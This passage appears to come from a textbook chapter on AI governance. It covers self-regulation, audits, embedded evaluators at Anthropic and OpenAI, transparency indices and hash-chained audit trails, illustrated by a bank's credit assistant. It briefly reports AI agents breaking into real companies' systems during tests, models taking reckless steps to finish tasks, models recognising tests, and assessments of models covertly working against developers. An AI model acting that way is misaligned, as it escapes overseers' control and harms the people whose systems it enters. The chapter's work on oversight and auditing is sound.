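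It makes sense to let expectations count, because benchmark results describe models a company has already built, and a company that waited for them would apply its safeguards late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. The filing did not identify the future models, give a date, or specify the size of the expected acceleration.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, the company plans to:

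- carry out ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- report on all of this, subject to outside review

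In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

On 30 November, 20 days after the filing, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

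Anthropic gave a reason for the delay other than the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei presented the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards following laws that he wanted governments to pass. The threshold may still have influenced the decision, but the policy did not require a six-week pause.

Anthropic's pause on releasing its next model suggests that a company will sometimes slow down even when its competitors do not. Investors did not seem to mind, as *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after break-ins by its own agents that summer. These delays were short, however, so they do not show what a company would do if safety required it to wait a year while a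 competitor took its customers.

### Promises to governments

Companies also make commitments jointly, usually at a government's request. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and trust, and others joined later. OpenAI (2023) reported on its progress three months after the July commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) independently scored the 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The worst results were for protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

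The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The scores are better evidence about disclosure than about conduct, and a company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security. But a promise to the public is of limited use if the public cannot find out whether the company kept it. Companies could have let a trusted outsider confirm their security without revealing the details.

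Compliance with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, would be even harder to score because the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A signatory could postpone a measure indefinitely, or accept much more risk than its competitors, without clearly breaking its commitments.

### What a deployer can do

The bank cannot cancel a model or change how the provider trains it, but it can decide how its own staff use the model. A reasonable set of internal rules would have five parts.

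The bank needs an inventory of every task for which staff use an LLM, with the product, the data it receives and the person responsible. A list of purchased products would miss many of these tasks, because software companies add LLMs to products the bank already has, and staff use public chatbots without telling anyone. The same product may need several entries, because drafting a credit memo is much riskier than tidying up meeting minutes.

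Before deployment, someone outside the team that wants the system should check that it meets conditions set in advance, such as a maximum error rate for income figures. Their approval should lapse if the model, the documents it receives or its purpose changes significantly. Otherwise, a system approved for summarising letters could gradually end up recommending refusals.

One named manager should be responsible for the credit assistant and have the authority to switch it off. If the rules make "the business" responsible for errors, each team can reasonably assume that another team is dealing with them.

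**Supplier contracts.** The most useful term for the bank would be the right to keep the old version of the model for, say, 60 days after an update, so that staff could test the new version on old loan files before switching. Notice alone is less useful, because a bank that learns of an update on the day it takes effect has no time to test it. The contract should also require the provider to help investigate errors and allow the bank to leave without losing its records.

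A governance committee of managers from lending, technology, risk, legal and customer service would decide difficult cases and review the rest periodically. Including customer service matters because complaints may reveal errors that tests missed.

The available evidence suggests that many organisations have no finished AI governance policy. For its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, IBM studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach and found that 63 per cent had no such policy or were still developing one. Of those with a policy, only 34 per cent regularly checked for AI that staff used without permission. Organisations that have suffered a breach may be worse managed than average, and more organisations will have written policies since. The lack of regular checks is probably the more lasting problem, since writing a policy is much easier than finding out whether staff follow it.

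Committees can have the same weakness. Axon, a US company that makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an outside AI ethics board. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools despite the board's vote. Nine board members publicly resigned, and Axon paused the project, apparently in response.

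Axon's board could only advise, and a bank's committee might have no more power. It might also review systems only after the bank has paid for them, when rejecting them is expensive, or meet every three months while the provider updates the model every few weeks. The bank could then show a regulator minutes of a discussion about the credit assistant, but officers would use the assistant exactly as before.

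A simple check is to count how many proposals the committee has refused, delayed or changed. A committee that has approved 40 out of 40 without conditions is probably not doing much, though staff may be dropping bad proposals because they expect a refusal. The bank could test this by asking teams what they changed or abandoned before applying.

### Speed and expertise against the conflict of interest

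Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies can act faster than legislatures. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) points out that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and AI may change completely in that time. OpenAI's response to the summer's incident supports the argument for self-regulation. The company tightened its security within weeks, while the EU was postponing its high-risk rules by more than a year.

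Companies also know more about their models. An official could hardly have specified in advance how to detect suspicious activity inside Astra, because OpenAI held the necessary evidence. Amodei adds that good practices spread through competition. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is plausible for practices that recruits can see and care about, but competition for recruits seems less likely to make payslip summaries more accurate.

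When companies set their own rules, the people who judge whether a model is safe enough also benefit from selling it. If the evidence is unclear, as it was for Anthropic's acceleration figures, a company under commercial pressure can choose the more convenient interpretation even in good faith. A deployer has the same problem on a smaller scale if the manager who promised savings from the credit assistant also decides whether its error rate is acceptable.

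AI companies partly accept that they should not set the rules alone. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In his November essay, Amodei calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and the pace of development. Such laws could still use much of the companies' expertise by letting them design their own safeguards while someone else decides whether those safeguards are adequate. Laws requiring developers to publish their frameworks are a start because they make it harder to abandon a rule quietly, but they don't ensure that the rules are strong.

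## Audits and outside assessment

Companies that judge their own safeguards have an interest in finding them adequate, so regulators, customers and many AI researchers want others to assess them. An audit is a structured examination of an organisation, a model or an application against stated criteria. Auditors of LLMs have few agreed rules, unlike financial auditors, who have worked under detailed legal rules for generations. In 2026, AI companies could largely set the terms of the most thorough outside assessments.

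### The three-layered audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers because each organisation in the supply chain sees only part of what matters about an LLM.

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The provider's procedures, incentives and management systems | The model, after initial training and before anyone builds it into a product | A product built on the model |
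| Evidence | Internal documents, staff, and records of design choices and training | Benchmark results, tests with unusual or hostile inputs, and the training data | The product's stated purpose, its outputs and their effects on people |
| Criteria | Good practice in software development and risk management; the law | Performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness | The law, industry standards, and the uses the provider intended |
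| Output | A full report to the provider's directors, with extracts for regulators and customers | A report on the model's limitations, for the provider and for companies that build on the model | Published results, at least in summary, and logs of the product's effects |

For the bank whose credit memo misstated an applicant's income, the governance audit would take place at the provider. The auditor would ask who approves an update to the model, which tests it must pass and who tells customers about it. If the auditor found that staff test every update for harmful content but never for how well the model reads documents, the auditor could recommend such a test, but the provider would decide whether to introduce it.

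The model audit is the hardest to design because the auditor doesn't know how customers will use the model. Mökander and colleagues would test characteristics that relate to a social or ethical risk, carry over predictably to products, and are measurable with existing tools. They leave unjust discrimination mainly to the application audit because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and country. They include truthfulness and suggest testing it with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 fields, but warn that a high score doesn't show that a model will be truthful in specialised tasks such as reading payslips.

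In an application audit, the auditor first checks that the product's purpose is lawful and ethical and fits the uses the provider intended. The auditor then examines the product's effects on people, regardless of its purpose. Suppose a bank's auditor checks 1,000 memos and finds ten wrong income figures. The system would pass on its overall error rate, which is just within the bank's limit of 1 per cent. But if six of those errors concern the 100 self-employed applicants, their error rate is 6 per cent, compared with about 0.4 per cent for everyone else.

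Mökander and colleagues want the findings from each layer to feed the others. In the bank case, this could work as follows:

1. The model auditor reports that the model often misreads scanned tables.
2. The application auditor checks whether the bank has allowed for this, for example by having credit officers open every scanned payslip.
3. The bank's logs show that errors persist in the tax returns of self-employed people, and the bank passes this on to the provider.
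4. The provider corrects the model and revises its documentation.
5. The next governance auditor checks whether the provider has a reliable process for acting on such reports.

Providers update their models much more often than these audits take place. If a provider updates its model every six weeks and the model audit is annual, the audit describes the current model for at most six weeks of the year. The proposal includes continuous monitoring only for applications, so the bank itself would have to notice the effects of the eight or so updates between audits.

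The design also omits an audit of the bank's own governance. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for companies that build products on LLMs, but thought there were too many such companies for this to be practical. An application auditor might therefore find that officers miss errors without examining why the bank gives them two minutes per memo. The proposal suggests using industry regulators where they exist, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, and a bank's financial supervisor could similarly fill part of this gap.

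Mökander and colleagues admit three limitations. Auditors have no agreed way to measure concepts such as truthfulness, and a measure can stop being useful once companies aim at it. No established set of institutions exists to carry out the audits. Audits also cannot remove every risk, because some risks, such as deliberate misuse, do not come from the technology alone. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) extend the design to models that produce images and other media. They leave open who should conduct the audits and how to ensure that somebody acts on the results, which have been the most contested matters in practice.

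### What auditors can learn from different kinds of access

An auditor's conclusions can only be as good as the evidence they can access. The table lists four levels of access, each of which usually includes the ones above it.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What the auditor still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the provider claims, and whether the claims are complete and consistent | Whether the claims are true |
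| Queries to the model or product | How it responds to chosen inputs, including differences between groups | Why it responds that way, and how it behaves in situations nobody tried |
| Model internals and training data | Whether the model has memorised personal data, and what its training rewarded | Whether staff follow the company's procedures |
| Company records and staff | Who made which decision, on what evidence, and whether monitoring works in practice | Anything that nobody recorded or mentioned, or that lies outside the agreed scope |

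Mökander and colleagues call for the fullest access for governance audits and access to the model itself for model audits. For application audits, they think queries and public documents are often enough. That seems too little for the bank case. An auditor who could only query the credit assistant might find wrong income figures, but would also need the bank's logs to tell whether the retrieval system had fetched the wrong document or the model had misread the right one.

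Outsiders with little access to a system can still achieve a lot. Mökander and colleagues cite a study which found that commercial gender classification systems were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. After the researchers published their findings, all the providers quickly improved their systems. Auditing from outside works well when the harm is visible in the outputs and the researchers know what to look for.

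Neither condition holds for some of the risks that concern the largest developers. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally, that the risk depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo tests models for deception and wants to work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its main example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is a good one, because the break-in arose much earlier in development and testing a finished model could not have prevented it.

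Preparing records for an outsider can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while assembling material for the nonprofit evaluator METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the fourth incident if it had not agreed to share the transcripts with METR.

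### Assessors inside AI companies

In early 2026, METR tried a deeper form of assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). In September, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

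Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six staff had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information but cannot veto what they publish. The company's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

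On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. They may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table compares the five arrangements. Its details of OpenAI's pilot come from Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from the assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
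|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and research | Six staff with "employee-like" access | Redactions but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, with restrictions on what employees have told the assessors |
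| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Goodfire's researchers use its own analysis platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general terms |
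| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI's pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published three days before OpenAI's announcement, that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to carry out a fuller assessment in early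 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

Access to staff matters because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. Under the terms Apollo Research published, its team cannot report what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs, to report this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this sort of right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

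The restriction on Transluce is more troubling. Its staff can examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they cannot publish the results. Apollo expects some of the most severe risks to arise during internal use, and the EU AI Act may not apply there. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but customers and the public will learn only about models already on sale.

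### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, and in reviews from May, October and November 2026 it broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found fault with the argument.

The May review concerned a claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the claim because evidence outside the report, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in the key fields. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. It objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative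 one. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR reviewed the public text along with five passages that Anthropic had removed from it, a draft of an internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. This access let METR check the argument more closely than most outsiders could.

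METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against their developers' intentions. The METR team's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The team called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

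Limited capability is good evidence that a model was safe in July, but poor evidence that its successors will be. If Anthropic's methods would not detect a higher risk, the company could reach the same reassuring conclusion about a more dangerous model. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report, under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto or redact the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

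METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. If so, the limited capability that reassured METR in October may not last long.

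Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss, which is much better than silent deletion. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second opinion would be most valuable in such cases, but readers cannot form their own and have to trust METR's.

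The assessment exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Its public August report put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the company had plausibly exceeded that figure overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's work may have influenced Anthropic's announcement, five days later, that it had met its threshold for accelerated research.

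### Who pays, and who has to act

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Its agreement with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with this. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation work over five years, and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but its evaluators may still be reluctant to embarrass a client and business partner.

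An evaluator can depend on a company without receiving a fee. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR seeks donations and wrote that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026 (METR, 2025). AI companies have also given it access to models and free usage, according to METR's website. If a company withdrew that access, METR could no longer do much of the work that donors pay for. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings.

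Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff to oversee Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

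The point about social ties is reasonable, but METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the idea that those ties have silenced it. A sceptic could reply that METR still accepted Anthropic's main conclusions, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the redacted evidence. The point about revocable access is more serious. A listed company also chooses and pays its auditor, but the law requires the audit, limits the auditor's other ties to the company and lets regulators punish a bad audit. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove those examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices.

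OpenAI also controls much of the scope of its pilot. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to give it and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce intends to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI more reason not to refuse unreasonably.

None of the published terms requires Anthropic or OpenAI to act on a finding. METR can ask questions, reach a judgement and publish much of it, but any consequences must come from others, such as a board, a regulator or customers. The European Commission could impose them for models sold in the EU, using its powers under the AI Act. The refused loan applicant gains little from any of these assessments, because they concern catastrophic risks and deception, and no assessor has been asked to check whether a model reads payslips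 correctly.

### Proposals for an audit profession

Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a partial standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Transluce will use it to describe the terms of its work at OpenAI. If all assessors did the same, readers could compare the access that different companies allow, but they would still need a separate standard for how safe a model should be.

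With assurance levels, readers would know how much confidence an audit supports. Accountants already distinguish between "reasonable" assurance, which requires extensive checks, and "limited" assurance, which requires fewer. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels for advanced AI. The lowest involves some testing by outsiders with limited access, and the highest would require evidence strong enough to support an international treaty. On such a scale, METR's October review would rank well below its November assessment of the same company.

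Accreditation means an official body checks whether auditors are competent and impartial. The 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. It covers audits of management systems, so meeting it would not qualify a firm to judge whether a model deceives its users. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

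Even with standards, the question of who should employ the auditors would remain open. Mökander and colleagues list five possibilities: private firms paid by the provider, a government agency, an industry body funded by members' fees, nonprofits, and an international organisation. Private firms can adapt quickly but need to stay on good terms with their clients. An agency could be more independent and uniform but might delay releases. As a compromise, all large providers could pay into a fund, and an independent body could choose the assessors. A provider could then no longer replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one, and the industry would still cover the cost.

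Outside assessment could be expensive. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year, while METR was asking for about $5 million for each area of work. These sums pay for very different amounts of work, but they suggest that nonprofits would struggle to assess every major developer on donations alone. Cost is a greater problem for small providers and for deployers. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for all providers but use application audits more selectively. Banks that use the same model could save money by jointly commissioning an audit of it, with tests on payslips and tax returns. Each bank would then check only its own retrieval systems and procedures.

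Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers and details of training methods could help competitors. These reasons justify withholding information from the public, but apply much less to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. Providers could give a regulator the complete report and publish a redacted version, and the regulator could judge whether each redaction was necessary. Transluce's agreement also provides for a complete report and a redacted public version, but the complete report goes to an OpenAI board committee instead of a regulator.

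False reassurance is harder to prevent, because a company can advertise that experts have examined its model and few customers will check what they examined. Gyges fears that METR's presence at Anthropic could make proper oversight seem unnecessary, and Mökander and colleagues warn that claims about audits may make harms worse if nobody can verify them. Auditors can reduce this risk by stating on the first page of their report which version of the model they examined, when they examined it, what access they had and which uses were out of scope. A bank should check these details before relying on an audit, because METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low in July is not evidence that a model updated in November can copy an income figure from a payslip.

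## Documentation, logs and incident reports

Outside assessors depend heavily on records that companies keep. Documentation describes a model when the provider releases it, logs show what a system did in use, and incident reports describe what went wrong. The table shows who usually writes and reads each type of record.

| Record | Contents | Who produces it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | Intended uses, test results and known limitations at release | The provider | Anyone, if the provider publishes it |
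| Datasheet | Where a dataset came from, how people collected it and what they may use it for | Whoever assembled the dataset | Anyone, if published |
| Log | Inputs, outputs, versions, changes and approvals | Whoever runs that part of the system | Staff with permission, and auditors or regulators who obtain access |
| Incident report | What happened, whom it affected and what the organisation did about it | Usually the organisation that discovers the problem | The recipient, such as a regulator; others only if someone tells them |

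### Model cards, system cards and datasheets

A model card summarizes one model. A system card also covers the safeguards and other software around the model, and the largest developers now use the term for long reports on their pre-release tests. A bank choosing an LLM could use either to check, for instance, whether the provider has tested the model on scanned tables.

These documents are much less useful for explaining a particular error. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that they record what the provider intended, while the system in use may have changed since. The researchers also say that documentation requires the fewest resources of any accountability mechanism and is the easiest to mistake for accountability itself.

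A system card can describe only behaviour that the provider's tests revealed. Anthropic had reported in its system cards mild cases of its models rationalising harmful actions or taking reckless steps to finish a task. But in September 2026 it admitted that its pre-release tests had not shown how severe this behaviour could be. By then, its models had broken into several companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

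A risk assessment also has to appear before the model is adopted if it is to help customers decide whether to adopt it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control. This was the group's allegation, not a finding by the state.

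### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much AI companies disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each one satisfied. A foundation model, such as an LLM, is a general model that developers can adapt to many uses. The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. It covers the companies' main models as of May 2025.

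| Part of the index | Indicators | Average points | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power | 34 | 9.2 | 27% |
| The model, including its capabilities, risks and release | 30 | 13.8 | 46% |
| Use of the model, including monitoring and effects on society | 36 | 17.8 | 49% |

The companies' average total score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy.

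Most companies publish test results, but outsiders can rarely reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. This matters to a bank because a model may score well on a test of reading financial documents if those documents were in its training data.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures measure different things because only nine indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. They also made some indicators stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, whereas in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

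The set of companies also changed. The 2025 edition included DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and they averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been roughly half as large. Even this comparison is inexact, because five of the 14 companies in the 2024 edition were missing in 2025.

Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. In 2024, many companies used these reports to publish information for the first time. In 2025, the team itself had to collect public information on Anthropic and Mistral, so their lower scores may partly reflect the lack of a report, although declining to submit one is also a way of being less transparent.

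There is some direct evidence that companies became less transparent. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index is good evidence that companies disclosed little in 2025, but weaker evidence that they disclosed much less than in 2024.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. But a company earns a point just for disclosing something, whether or not the disclosure is accurate or the model is good.

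### An audit trail for a language model

A bank needs logs to find out which prompt its system used on a particular afternoon, because public documents don't contain that information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a single time-ordered record of technical events and the human decisions behind them. Developers' existing tools log many technical details, such as training settings, but often leave out who approved a change and why.

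| Stage | What goes into the trail | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Sources and licences of the data, filtering, training settings, test results and the decision to release | Whether a problem may go back to the original model |
| Choice of model | Exact version, supplier, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, and the person responsible | What the organisation knew and accepted at the start |
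| Adaptation and testing | Versions of training data, prompts and retrieval index; test results; approvals and exceptions | What staff had tested when they approved the system |
| Deployment | The live version, its prompts and settings, its users, and who can change it | What was running at the time and whether anyone had approved that use |
| Operation | Usage, regular checks, complaints, incidents and updates | What changed, when staff noticed a problem and what they did |

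Managers would record their decisions as approvals, waivers or attestations, each with a named owner, a reason and a scope. For example, a lending manager might waive a payslip test for two weeks so that the credit assistant can launch on time. If nobody runs the test afterwards, the audit trail will contain an expired waiver and no test result, and the manager will find it hard to claim that someone else was responsible for the test.

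The trail also needs protection, since an organisation under investigation has a reason to alter it. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string, and even a small change to the text produces a completely different string. Each entry's hash depends on its own contents and on the hash before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(entry<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>i−1</sub>)

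SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A checking program recalculates the hashes in order and reports the first mismatch.

A simple hash chain has two weaknesses. A person who controls the whole file could edit entry 40 and then recalculate every later hash. They could also delete the last ten entries, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. The organisation can address both weaknesses by giving an outsider a copy of a recent hash. If the bank sent its auditor the latest hash every night, the auditor could detect later changes to any entry up to that point. Ojewale and colleagues suggest similar protections, including digital signatures, outside timestamping services and a ledger run by a neutral party. None of these prevents someone from making a false entry.

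As a proof of concept, the team wrote a small open-source Python library. It logs training runs, datasets and basic information about requests to a model, and lets managers record approvals without touching the application's code. It then checks the hash chain. The library shows that developers can record all these events in one log with little new code.

The paper does not show how well the design would work in a real organisation. Its sample log comes from demonstration components, and its two cases, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, are hypothetical. The library covers only part of the design, and reliable coordination between several organisations' logs is left to future research. We also don't yet know whether auditors would find such trails useful or whether staff would behave differently because of them, and the team calls for studies of both.

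### Tracing the wrong income figure

Suppose the applicant earns €3,200 a month but the credit memo gives €2,300. To find where the error arose, the bank needs an identifier that links every record of the application, the time of each step, and the following fields.

| Possible origin | Fields the bank needs |
|---|---|
| Source document | The original image, its identifier and hash, when it arrived and who supplied it |
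| Retrieval | The text that software extracted from the image, the search query, the version of the search index, and the passages returned |
| Model | The exact model version, the bank's prompt, the settings, the complete input and the unedited output |
| Later edit | Each saved version of the memo, who changed it and when |

An investigator can then work backwards from the memo:

1. Compare the final memo with the model's unedited output. If the output gave €3,200, a person or another program changed the figure afterwards.
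2. If the output was already wrong, compare it with the passages the model received. If they gave only €3,200, the model misreported them.
3. If the passages gave €2,300, compare them with the original documents. The software may have misread the scan, or the search may have returned an old payslip.
4. If the current payslip itself says €2,300, the bank needs to ask the applicant or the employer.

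An error may involve more than one component. If the search returned both an old payslip and the current one, and the model used the old figure, the retrieval system and the model both contributed.

The exact model version is the field most likely to be missing from the bank's log. Many providers let customers request a model by a general name that always points to the latest version, so the log could look the same before and after an update. Ojewale and colleagues propose that a provider publish a signed reference containing the version and a few hashes, which would let the bank link its log to the provider's without seeing the weights. The bank would have to negotiate for such a reference. Even then, the two companies' records might not fit together, because Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standard format for recording how a system produced each output.

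The bank also has to keep the text of requests and responses, because by default a log of this kind may hold only their hashes. A hash can confirm that a saved memo is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct the memo from it.

### What a log cannot prove

A log records the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. If the provider updates the model on Monday and wrong figures appear on Tuesday, the update is an obvious possible cause, but a large employer might also have changed the layout of its payslips that week.

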